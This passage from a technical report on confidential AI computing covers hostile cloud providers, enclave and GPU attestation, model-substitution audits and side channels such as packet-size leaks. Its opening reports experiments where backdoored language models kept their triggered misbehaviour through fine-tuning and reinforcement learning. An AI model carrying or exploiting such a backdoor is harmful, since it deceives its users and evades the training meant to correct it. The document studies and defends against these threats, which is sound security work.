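| 7 billion parameters | Prepared to persist | – | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | Ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
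| 30 billion parameters | Prepared to persist | – | 37% | 36% |

Training on examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each figure comes from 100 triggered cases, so a difference of one or two points is too small to be meaningful. None of the models misbehaved in the 100 matching cases without a trigger.

The evidence for the largest model is weaker than the table suggests. Its clean version solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored versions solved only 6.7 and 5.3 percent at release. A developer who compared them with the published model would have noticed the drop immediately. The same comparison would not have exposed the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model, because its clean version solved none of the tasks.

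In these experiments, the attacker supplies a model and then loses control of it. The same happens if the hospitals download their model and retrain it themselves on new cases. In managed fine-tuning, the provider has an easier job because it also runs the later training and can put the backdoor back.

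## Goals at inference

Inference means running a trained model to get answers. What a hostile provider can gain from it depends on who owns the model. The client may own the model and run it on rented machines, as the three hospitals would with their diagnostic model. Or the provider may own it, and the client can only send it questions, called prompts, and read the answers. For example, a doctor might paste a patient's notes into a commercial chatbot and ask for a summary.

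| | Client's model on rented machines | Provider's model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secret from the provider | Secret from the client |
| Prompts and answers | Secret from the provider | Secret from the provider |
| Which model answers | The client knows which one it uploaded, but not which one runs | Only the provider knows |
| What the client can compare answers with | Its own copy of the model | Usually nothing, unless the weights are public |

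Many services mix the two. A hospital might use one company's model on another company's machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the three parties distrust one another. The model's owner fears that the operator will copy the weights, the data's owner fears that either of them will read the data, and the operator fears that the others' programs will attack its machines. Resellers, who pass a client's requests on to someone else's model, may own no machines, but they can read every prompt and misreport which model answered it.

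### Privacy and veracity

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) divides what an untrustworthy operator can do into violations of privacy and veracity. Privacy is at risk because the operator can see all the data on its computers. Veracity is at risk because the operator can pretend to run the program and data the client requested, run something else, and return a false result. Copying weights and reading prompts violate privacy, while serving a cheaper model and changing answers violate veracity.

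A system can keep a client's inputs private without ensuring that the provider's answers are correct, and vice versa. Talaria hides prompts from the provider but would not detect wrong results. A client that tests a service's answers may discover that the provider is not running the promised model, but the provider still sees everything the client sends.

Enclaves aim at both goals. Trask and colleagues say that enclaves achieve them only if the operator and the chip manufacturer do not collude, an assumption that is harder to rely on when the operator makes its own chips. They tried the approach with a group that wanted to evaluate a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without revealing its test questions, which could otherwise end up in later training data. Google did not want to hand over the model's weights. Both sides checked an attestation report from an enclave with an Nvidia H100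 graphics processor on Google's cloud, sent in their secrets, and received only the agreed results.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code. The scheme allows this if the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This rules out the obvious ways of leaking the questions, but it may not rule out the page-fault trick, in which hidden code signals to the operating system through the memory it touches. Here the model's owner also ran the cloud, so it could have received those signals.

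The report also doesn't show that the public gets the same model. It identifies the software in the enclave, so the evaluators would need further evidence, such as a published hash of the weights and a way to check the public service against it.

### Copying the weights

When the client owns the model, anyone who can read the rented server's memory can copy the weights. In NVIDIA's design, a separate key server releases the weights' decryption key only after attestation, the same kind of handshake that protects the hospitals' X-rays. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, notes that the client's application still has to secure its own network and storage connections.

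When the provider owns the model, the client may try to steal it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, describes an attack that recovered one layer of several OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack used log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each possible next token on a log scale. Providers then restricted access to them. This protects the weights, but it also removes some of the best evidence a client could use to check which model is answering.

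Talaria tries to protect both parties' secrets. Its enclave has to subtract MW, the product of its secret mask and the provider's weights, without learning the weights W. It therefore publishes a matrix M_pub with m rows, fewer than the d rows of W, and the provider returns M_pub W. The enclave builds every mask as M = M_pvt M_pub, where M_pvt is secret and fresh, so it can compute

MW = M_pvt (M_pub W)

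Infinitely many matrices W would give the same M_pub W, so the client can't solve for the weights.

But the same choice seems to weaken the protection of the prompt. Suppose d = 2 and M_pub is the single row (1, 1). Every mask then has the form (r, r). If the prompt's numbers are (e₁, e₂), the provider receives (e₁ + r, e₂ + r) and can subtract one from the other to get e₁ − e₂ without knowing r. In general, the mask cancels in at least d − m independent linear combinations of the numbers. Increasing m leaves fewer of them but reveals more about W to the client, and once M_pub has d independent rows, the client can solve for W.

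Huang and colleagues describe their masks as covering the full space, but a product of these two matrices cannot do that when m is less than d. They measured the low reconstruction rate using existing attacks. An attack that started from the unmasked combinations might do better.

### Reading and keeping prompts

The client has little control over a prompt once it reaches the provider. One adversary that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider in *Here is a GIFT* is a privileged administrator of an outsourced service who collects users' data for training.

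Prompts can also leak by accident. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats. Shi and colleagues deliberately produced a similar leak by exploiting a flaw in an older version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, to make it reuse one user's stored data for everyone. When two simulated users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both got a reply greeting Alice.

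The remedy keeps readable prompts away from the serving software. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens, so the provider can't learn the text by watching the tokenizer's memory accesses. The device then encrypts the tokens with that user's key. The serving software schedules the work but handles only ciphertext. A monitor of 5,600 lines of code decrypts the data just before the graphics processor needs it and checks that no user's data flows into another's answer. In the version that distrusts the provider, the monitor runs inside an enclave. The design lowered throughput by 4 to 10.7 percent.

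Without the provider's help, the client can only change what it sends. Zhou and colleagues found five schemes of this kind, which replace sensitive words or keep part of the work on a local model. A hospital could strip names and dates from its notes before asking for a summary. These schemes hide explicit identifiers better than they hide the request's topic, and stronger privacy settings make the answers less useful.

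### What encrypted traffic gives away

Answers also travel back to the user. The provider runs the data centre's network, and other companies carry the traffic from there. Encryption hides the text from all of them, but not the size and timing of the packets.

Chatbots usually send text as the model produces it. If each token travels in its own packet, the packet's size reveals the token's length. Suppose a model answers "The patient has pneumonia", each word is one token, and encryption and addressing add a constant 60 bytes. The packets are then 63, 68, 64 and 70 bytes long, counting the spaces. Subtracting 60 gives token lengths of 3, 8, 4 and 10. Many sentences fit these lengths, but far fewer are likely, and a language model can rank them by likelihood.

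Weiss and colleagues tried this on traffic from commercial assistants. Zhou and colleagues report that a model trained to infer responses from packet lengths reconstructed 29 percent of them and identified the topic of 55 percent. An observer who learns that someone asked about a particular cancer or about bankruptcy may not need the exact words.

An enclave doesn't stop packet sizes from revealing information about an answer, because the leak happens after the encrypted answer has left the enclave. The service could send several tokens together, which would make the display less immediate, or pad every packet to the same size, which would increase traffic. Even then, the total length of the answer would remain visible unless the service padded that too.

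Response times can also reveal what other users have sent. Many services store the work they have done on a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. Someone who can send prompts to the same service can guess the beginning of another user's prompt and check whether the reply starts sooner. According to a summary by Zhou and colleagues, Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in late 2024. They detected this reuse at eight, seven of which shared the stored work between users.

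### Serving a cheaper model

A provider saves money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Zhou and colleagues define the honest alternative, service integrity, with two conditions that must hold for every prompt x:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

In the first condition, M\* is the model the client paid for, S is whatever actually answers, and D measures how far apart their distributions of answers are. The condition allows a difference of ε because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. In the second condition, c is the bill, τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, and π is the published price. The bill matters because some models write long hidden reasoning before they answer. The client pays for those tokens but never sees them, and there are often more than ten times as many of them as there are tokens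 in the answer.

A provider can substitute a different model even when the client only rents its machines. Jin and colleagues point out that a provider could serve the base model, or a small imitation of the client's fine-tuned model, while claiming to serve the fine-tuned one. A client with its own copy of the model can at least compare answers, but a client using the provider's own model usually has nothing to compare them with.

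*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a provider can make model substitution harder to detect. The provider can use the right model with its weights rounded to fewer bits (quantization), replace the model for only a random share of requests, recognize test questions and answer them with the right model, or restrict the information it returns.

### What auditors have found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned the question into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model and collects several answers from each. Let k be the similarity of two answers, such as the share of positions where their text agrees. The test then computes

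(average k between two service answers) + (average k between two trusted answers) − 2 × (average k between a service answer and a trusted answer)

"Model Equality Testing" measures the distance between a set of answers from a provider and a set from the model's original weights. The distance is close to zero if both sets come from the same model. In mid-2024 the paper tested 31 endpoints, each being one model at one provider, across nine commercial providers and four of Meta's openly published Llama models. At 11 of the endpoints, the answers differed from those of Meta's own weights.

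That doesn't mean that 11 providers cheated, because an honest provider might add hidden instructions to each prompt or use a different temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. To test how much such settings matter, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with themselves under six configurations. *Model Equality Testing* raised a false alarm in 29 of the 30 comparisons.

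*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers, which offer access to models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. The study found 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and audited three of them on eight models each. Its main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions and matches the answers against a library of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model unusually poorly. LLMmap was right 96 percent of the time in tests where the true model was known.

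Some of the mismatches look like fraud. At two resellers, requests for GPT-5 returned answers that most resembled GLM-4, a small open Chinese model. But at one reseller GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, at another GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and at two resellers Gemini 2.0 Flash matched its successor. Resellers have little to gain from upgrading their customers, so these four cases may be due to tool errors or careless routing.

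A reseller's model can match the advertised one and still give less accurate answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent, compared with 83.82 percent for Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. The cause might be a changed setting rather than a changed model, but that distinction would matter little to a doctor relying on the answers.

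Fang and colleagues' own method raised no false alarms in the 30 comparisons above. It uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model gives the same answer every time but other models often give a different one. The answers need not be correct, because the test checks only whether the endpoint's answers match the official model's. An endpoint fails if its answers differ from the official model's clearly more often than the official model's answers differ from one another.

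Fang and colleagues' test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. Two were close to the threshold, so the evidence is strong for only five. The clearest case was an endpoint sold as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its answers differed from the official service's on 47.9 percent of the questions, whereas the official service's own answers changed on 4.3 percent when the researchers asked it the same questions again. Seven platforms sold this model at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on only one, as one would expect if some sellers were cutting costs, but the researchers say that establishing the cause would require independent evidence.

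| Audit | What the researchers tested | Endpoints | Method | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing* | Commercial providers of open Llama models | 31 | Similarity to answers from the published weights | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three unofficial resellers | 24 | Matching answers to a library of models | 11 (46%), plus 3 poor matches |
| Fang and colleagues | Six resale platforms | 28 | Agreement on obscure facts | 7 (25%) |

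These percentages don't show a trend, because the methods and the sellers differ. They also don't describe what customers get directly from a large developer such as OpenAI or Google. The two 2026 audits used the developers' official services as the standard, so they could not have detected substitution by the developers themselves. Zhou and colleagues note that for a closed model, an outsider can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

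A seller that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, sending it 10 percent of the requests cuts the cost by 8 percent. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, found that two earlier tests had no power to detect partial substitution from 200 short answers after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate honest differences in settings.

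Its own method looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. For each token, the auditor computes the surprisal s, the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives the token. It subtracts the average surprisal H that the model would expect at that point and adds up the differences over the answer:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the surprisal. An honest answer should have a z near zero. A hidden instruction or a different temperature tends to shift z for all the answers together, so the method first chooses the temperature that brings the batch back to zero, then counts the answers with z above 3.

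With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, the method caught the main substitute 33 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of request. It flagged at most 6.9 percent of audits at any of 26 ordinary endpoints. When the seller substituted the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform, and users sent ordinary requests, the method never caught 10 percent substitution and caught 25 percent substitution only 7 percent of the time. Auditors also need the advertised model's weights, so they can't use this method on Claude or GPT.

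### Inventing or changing answers

Jin and colleagues also describe a provider that skips the model for some requests and returns a stored or template answer to a similar question. A malicious provider could alter answers to steer the client's decisions or spread misinformation.

Shi and colleagues leave wrong answers out of their threat model because they assume that users can detect significantly degraded or incorrect output. Zhang and colleagues' results make this doubtful. One reseller seemed to be serving Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as GPT-4o-mini. On difficult science questions, the small model scored 42.93 percent and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61 percent. The gap was obvious only in competition mathematics, where the scores were 3.33 and 14.44 percent. Someone asking ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the substitution.

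Changing a single answer is even harder to detect. If a provider alters one answer in a million, the one about a particular patient, an audit of 200 randomly chosen requests has a 0.02 percent chance of including it. The auditor would also have to recognize the answer as wrong, and statistical tests are of little help because they detect patterns across many answers.

If the hospitals kept a copy of their diagnostic model, they can rerun any suspicious X-ray on their own computer and compare the results. Small differences in hardware would rarely turn "pneumonia" into "clear" except in borderline cases. The doctor with the chatbot can't check answers this way, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random and may give a different answer the second time even if the provider is honest.

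### The provider has to agree to the check

An enclave could address most of these goals at once, but clients can use one only if the provider offers it and lets them check its attestation. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic and hardware defences against the provider, and clients could adopt none of them without the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, clients can only edit their prompts or test the answers statistically. Even AFTune, which Jin and colleagues designed to let clients audit samples of the work afterwards, needs the provider to keep the records.

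Clients with their own model can rent confidential virtual machines with graphics processors from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, according to Huang and colleagues.

For hosted models, Zhou and colleagues name Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's own chips, as a production system that combines attestation with published software images. Google's Gemini pilot shows that a developer can run a proprietary model under mutual checks, but it was for selected evaluators, not ordinary customers. A provider does not meet the condition just by saying it uses confidential hardware, because the client must be able to verify the attestation report and know which software it should describe.

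Speed may not be the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead below 7 percent for most language model queries on Nvidia's H100, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Schambach and colleagues measured far more on a smaller model, so the overhead depends heavily on the workload. A provider that agrees must also disclose enough of its software for outsiders to check, and it can no longer read prompts, which it may want to do to investigate abuse or improve its models. A provider that intends to cheat has even more reason to refuse, although refusing is not evidence of cheating.

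Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST in the US. None gives customers a way to check which model answered them or whether they were billed for the right number of tokens. A hospital with a large contract could make attestation a condition of buying, while a doctor using a chatbot can choose another service or leave out the patient's details.

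## Which chips have to be trusted

A client with the right to attestation still has to decide whose chips to trust. Ohrimenko and colleagues trusted only the processor in 2016, when the processor did all the training. Today a training job keeps its data in a CPU enclave and does nearly all of its arithmetic on GPUs, usually made by another company. If the hospitals rent a server with eight GPUs, they have to trust at least nine chip packages, and in some configurations the switches and wires between them as well.

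The difficulty is that the images have to leave one package to reach the GPU in another. They travel over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in devices, and the provider controls this connection and can tap it.

### From the CPU enclave to the GPU

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its confidential GPUs solve this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest from NVIDIA's patents, the open parts of its driver and experiments on an H100. The enclave has to bring the GPU under its protection before hospital A releases the key to its X-rays and the images can move to the GPU.

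1. The GPU starts up. A small security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it, and on some boards a separate controller checks it too. The driver inside the enclave then hands over more firmware, for the processor that manages the GPU, and the GPU checks that signature as well. The provider can load altered firmware onto the card, but the card should refuse to run it.

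2. The enclave and the GPU agree on a secret. The driver and the GPU carry out a standard handshake that leaves both with the same master secret. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for each direction and for each part of the GPU that handles protected traffic.

3. The GPU shuts the host out. Ordinarily, an administrator can read a GPU's memory and settings over PCIe. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks access to most of the settings and to a protected region that covers most of the memory.

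4. The GPU attests, much as the CPU does, by signing a report on its firmware and configuration. Software in the enclave checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA.

5. The images cross in encrypted form. The enclave encrypts a batch and places it in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer. This is ordinary memory that the GPU and the host can both read. The GPU copies the batch, decrypts it and stores it in its protected memory. Results return the same way.

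The encryption in the last step also detects changes. For a batch x, the enclave computes

(c, t) = Enc(K, n, x)

where K is the key for that direction, n is a counter, c is the encrypted batch and t is a short tag that depends on all three inputs. The GPU has its own copy of K and n. It accepts the batch only if the tag matches, and both sides then move their counters on. If the provider changes c, the tag no longer matches. If it replays yesterday's batch, the GPU's counter has moved on and the tag fails again.

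In the CPU handshake, the hospitals can compute the expected measurement of their training program because they have the code. In step four, they cannot do this for the GPU's firmware because NVIDIA keeps most of it secret. Their software instead downloads a list of approved values from NVIDIA and compares it with the 64 measurements in the report. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. NVIDIA therefore vouches for the chip, writes its firmware and supplies the list of acceptable firmware. A valid report shows that a genuine GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but it does not tie that GPU to a particular server.

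NVIDIA (2025) explains in its August release notes that a protected GPU normally accepts no work until the client or the attestation software marks it as ready. A GPU in developer mode is not fully protected, but it starts out marked as ready. A client who skips attestation, which would reveal the mode, might send data to the GPU anyway.

### What outside researchers could check

Gu and colleagues examined whether data stays secret and unaltered as it moves between the two packages. They found six paths it can take.

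| Path | What it carries | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Instructions and status messages | Contents encrypted; headers and queue positions open to the host |
| Small transfers through the management processor | The driver's own data | Encrypted, but timing can reveal the size |
| Fault reports | Records of failed memory accesses | Encrypted, but the host can see when a new one arrives |
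| Unified memory | Data moved automatically between CPU and GPU memory | Mostly encrypted; some start-up queues exposed, though their commands carry signatures |
| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe memory after use | Signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Training data, weights and the client's GPU code | Unknown, because the software is closed |

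One weakness they found is in the command path. The host cannot read or forge a command, but it can see and change the pointers that mark which command comes next, so it might be able to repeat, drop or reorder commands. An attacker can easily find those pointers in a large memory because the table that lists their locations begins with its own address. The attacker can look for a page whose first entry equals the page's address.

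They also tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's settings from the host. With protection on, 99.78 percent of them returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most of the settings do, so the researchers could not tell whether those values matter.

None of this let them read a client's data, but they could not examine the path that carries the X-rays and the model. They saw CUDA fetch the right keys and call standard encryption functions, and inferred how it should use them. This is some evidence that the encryption works as promised, but it falls well short of verifying it. They also tested only single H100s with 2024 and 2025 software, so their findings provide little evidence about Blackwell. They reported everything to NVIDIA.

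### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA's first confidential GPUs belong to its Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200. The Blackwell generation followed, with the B200 and B300. The difference that matters most to the hospitals is how each generation protects the links between GPUs.

A GPU needs far more working memory than fits on the computing chip, so NVIDIA puts the H100's chip and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package. The strong adversary is assumed to be unable to get inside a sealed package, so the HBM counts as trusted, whereas a CPU's memory modules do not. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM. It relies on the firewall to keep out the host's software and on the packaging to keep out a technician with a probe. Gu and colleagues leave attacks on HBM out of scope because opening the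 package is difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. This seems a fair extension of the original assumption, but far more unencrypted data now depends on it than the few megabytes in a processor's cache.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that it does, but no cloud offered them a confidential Blackwell GPU to test. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) also describe the B200's memory as encrypted, but they took NVIDIA's security guarantees as given and measured only speed. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic to that memory. For the B200, the notes mention only encrypted transfers from the CPU.

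NVIDIA most likely encrypts memory when it is outside the package and otherwise relies on the package and the firewall. Asad and Grunseid found no slowdown in memory-heavy GPU work, which fits, though fast enough encryption hardware would give the same result. The hospitals should not count on encrypted HBM in a B200 unless NVIDIA confirms it for that product.

When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs run it together and exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, through switch chips called NVSwitches. A Hopper server can place eight GPUs and four switches in one enclave, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, the traffic between them is not encrypted. NVIDIA omitted encryption to improve performance, and its attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The client therefore has to trust all twelve chips and the wiring between them, which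 runs outside the chip packages.

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read NVLink traffic. The reply was that one could, but that NVLink is proprietary, so the attacker might struggle to get equipment that decodes it. That difficulty may stop a rogue technician, but it is less likely to stop a provider that owns thousands of these servers or a government with its own laboratories.

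Blackwell encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs, so the wires no longer have to be trusted. But in August 2025 a confidential B200 enclave could still hold only one GPU. By 2026 NVIDIA was advertising enclaves with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer |
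| GPU memory | In the package, unencrypted | In the package; the B200's release notes do not mention encryption |
| GPU to GPU | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one enclave | Up to eight | Up to eight, but one in August 2025 |
| Outside the packages, but still trusted | NVLink wiring, when using eight GPUs | None that NVIDIA describes |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode cannot replace its encryption keys while running, which is a further problem for long jobs. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could collect encrypted traffic over time and try to break it, and that transfers fail when the encryption counter runs out of values. Restarting the enclave addresses both problems, so the hospitals would need to schedule restarts from a checkpoint during a long run.

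### What the protection costs

Early measurements on Hopper suggested that confidential computing slowed GPUs only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) tested three language models on one H100 and found that throughput for single requests fell by 6.9 percent with 8 billion parameters, 4.6 percent with 14 billion and about zero with 70 billion. The last figure understates the slowdown, because the largest model produced only about 2.5 words or word pieces a second and so hardly used the encrypted path. On the faster H200 the losses were 8.8, 6.2 and 2.3 percent. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4.4 to 7.5 percent on an H100.

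The Blackwell figures depend much more on the software. Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight B200s. Each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds. If a program sends N pieces of work per step, the extra time is

extra time per step ≈ N × 12 µs

One popular serving program sent about 185 pieces of work for each step of text generation, so protection was expected to add 2.2 milliseconds per step. It added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 without protection, which cut throughput by about a third. In a synthetic test with 181 pieces of work per step, protection slowed the program by a factor of 2.41 when it sent them one by one and 1.04 when it bundled them.

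Another serving program lost 34 to 39 percent on an 8-billion-parameter model, because protection forced the GPU to wait while each new token travelled back to the CPU. After a software fix, the loss on a 72-billion-parameter model was within the noise in most tests. Fixed delays matter less on a larger model, so comparing these two results somewhat overstates the effect of the fix. But the fix reportedly also cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. Similar software delays may also account for some of the large overheads that Schambach and colleagues measured.

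Protection slows training more than serving, because the GPUs exchange much more data during training. On eight B200s, a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step with protection and 13.95 without, a 13 percent slowdown. In a lower-precision format, the slowdown was 24 percent. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown to NVLink encryption, which software cannot avoid. According to the reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, encryption would run at or near full speed, but in the measurements the links carried 10 to 18 percent less data and small transfers took about four times as long.

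| Who measured | Hardware | Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | One H100 or H200 | Serving | About 0 to 9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | One H100 | Serving | 4 to 8% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Four or eight B200s | Serving, well configured | 1.5 to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | One B200 | Serving, unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Eight B200s | Training | 11 to 13%, or 24% in low precision |
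| NVIDIA, 2026 | B300s | Serving | 1 to 7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises that protected GPUs reach up to 98 percent of normal performance. Its table shows an average loss of 4.9 percent for shorter prompts and 2.8 percent for longer ones. Most of these figures come from interested parties. NVIDIA sells the chips, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Zhu and several colleagues work for Phala Network, which builds on enclaves. *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, had support from Intel, whose processors it compared favourably with GPUs. Still, the figures roughly agree, and Asad and Grunseid reported large losses that a seller might prefer to leave out.

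The hospitals would probably notice little of this. Their X-ray model fits on one GPU, so NVLink doesn't matter. The encrypted path from the CPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second, or nearly 200,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, which is more than the GPU is likely to train on in a second.

### Training across many servers

A developer of large language models needs thousands of GPUs spread across many servers, and current products connect them poorly in confidential mode. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly, using a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's release notes list this technique as incompatible with confidential mode, because the network card is outside the enclave. Data must instead leave the GPU encrypted, enter the CPU enclave, cross the network under another layer of encryption, and go through the same steps in reverse at the other end. Chrapek and colleagues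 give a maximum of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones, and call this way of scaling inefficient.

For the 41-billion-parameter model, one full set of updates takes up 82 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it once between servers would take about 2 seconds at 40 gigabytes a second and about 27 seconds at 3 gigabytes a second, the latter roughly twice as long as the training step. Real systems split the traffic over several links and compute while they wait, so these times only indicate the scale of the problem. Asad and Grunseid confirmed in 2026 that confidential mode still blocked direct transfers, but they did not measure training across servers.

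The planned solution is to admit devices to the enclave and encrypt the PCIe connection in hardware, which would make the staging buffer unnecessary. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. For traffic between servers, the network card would have to join the enclave too, and the client would then have to trust its maker. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained initial support for encrypted links in February 2026, while NVIDIA's drivers still used the staging buffer.

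In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack from the generation after Blackwell, will join 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain that runs at close to unencrypted speed. If this works as described, a client could train a fairly large model inside one rack. NVIDIA's claim is about the connections inside the rack, so it does not answer the objection that confidential training is impractical on clusters of many racks. That objection still stands for the largest training runs, but it is wrong for a single server with eight GPUs, where the measured overhead is 10 to 25 percent.

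### When the provider designs the chip

So far we have assumed that the provider buys its chips from another company, but Amazon, Google and Apple also design their own. Amazon's Nitro hardware isolates virtual machines on its servers, and the certificates for its Nitro Enclaves lead back to Amazon. Google runs some of its AI services in enclaves built around its own accelerators (TPUs). Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses servers with Apple's chips to answer requests from its customers' devices.

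The strong adversary controls everything except the inside of the chip. This exception is meant to give the client one component that the provider did not make, but it does not do so if the provider designed the chip, wrote its firmware and holds the root signing key. Such a provider could sign a certificate for a device that protects nothing, and the client's checks would all succeed.

Such enclaves can still be worth having, because "the provider" stands for several attackers.

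| Attacker | Chip made by another company | Chip designed by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue administrator | Has to defeat the chip | Has to defeat the chip |
| Intruder in the server software | Has to defeat the chip | Has to defeat the chip |
| The provider's management | Needs the maker's help, or has to defeat the chip | Can instruct its own engineers |
| A government | May need to compel a second company | Can serve a single order on a single company |

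Nitro gives Amazon's customers real protection against a careless or malicious administrator, assuming that few employees can change the chips or use the signing keys. Customers still have to trust Amazon itself, which controls both.

### What published software and inspection add

Apple publishes its software images, so outsiders can study them for code that stores or copies requests. A customer's device can then send requests only to servers whose attestation report contains the fingerprint of a published image. If the list of fingerprints is public and nobody can quietly remove an entry, the provider also cannot give one customer special software without leaving evidence.

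This closes off the easiest way to cheat, changing the software, but it does not stop a provider that is willing to forge a report. Whoever holds the signing key can put h into a report from a server that runs something else, and the customer's device will accept it. But forgery requires the cooperation of the people who guard that key, and if one of them talks, the provider cannot easily explain it away as a misconfiguration. Publishing the software therefore raises a covert adversary's chance of getting caught, though nobody has measured by how much.

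Outside inspectors can examine the chip's design, its manufacture and the handling of the keys. They might confirm, for example, that the design has no hidden way to read protected memory and that no single employee can sign a certificate. Their findings apply only to the documents and chips they saw, and the provider usually chooses the inspector and the scope. Independent researchers can buy an Intel or AMD server processor and attack it without permission. They cannot do this with a chip that exists only in its designer's data centres, so flaws in it may stay hidden for longer.

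### The premise that provider and chip maker do not collude

In Trask and colleagues' evaluation of Gemini, Google owned both the model and the cloud, but Nvidia made the GPU, so Google could not have forged the GPU's report on its own. Every claim that an enclave protects a client from a hostile provider depends on their assumption that the operator and the chip maker do not collude. That assumption should also rule out help given under a government order.

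Each additional chip maker is another company that could betray the client, so the premise has to hold separately for each one. If the hospitals use an Intel CPU with an NVIDIA GPU, their images are readable inside both. A provider with Intel's help could fake the CPU enclave and read the images there, even if NVIDIA is honest. With NVIDIA's help, the provider could attach a fake GPU with a genuine certificate, and the CPU enclave would encrypt the images and send them to the fake GPU.

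Chip makers have strong reasons to refuse to forge a report for a cloud provider. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell to many competing clouds, and proof that any of them had done so would discredit the feature everywhere. Like the earlier argument from reputation, this depends on somebody finding out. The makers also depend on the large cloud companies as customers. All three are American, as are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the separation between maker and provider protects a European hospital less if it fears an American government order than if it fears only its provider.

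A client that doesn't use a GPU has fewer companies to trust. Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model, inside enclaves on Intel processors, which encrypt their memory modules and the links between processors. With small batches, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as the Intel processors for the same amount of text. The costs evened out at batches of 128, or with longer prompts. The hospitals could reasonably run their finished diagnostic model this way, one X-ray at a time, and use a GPU only for training.

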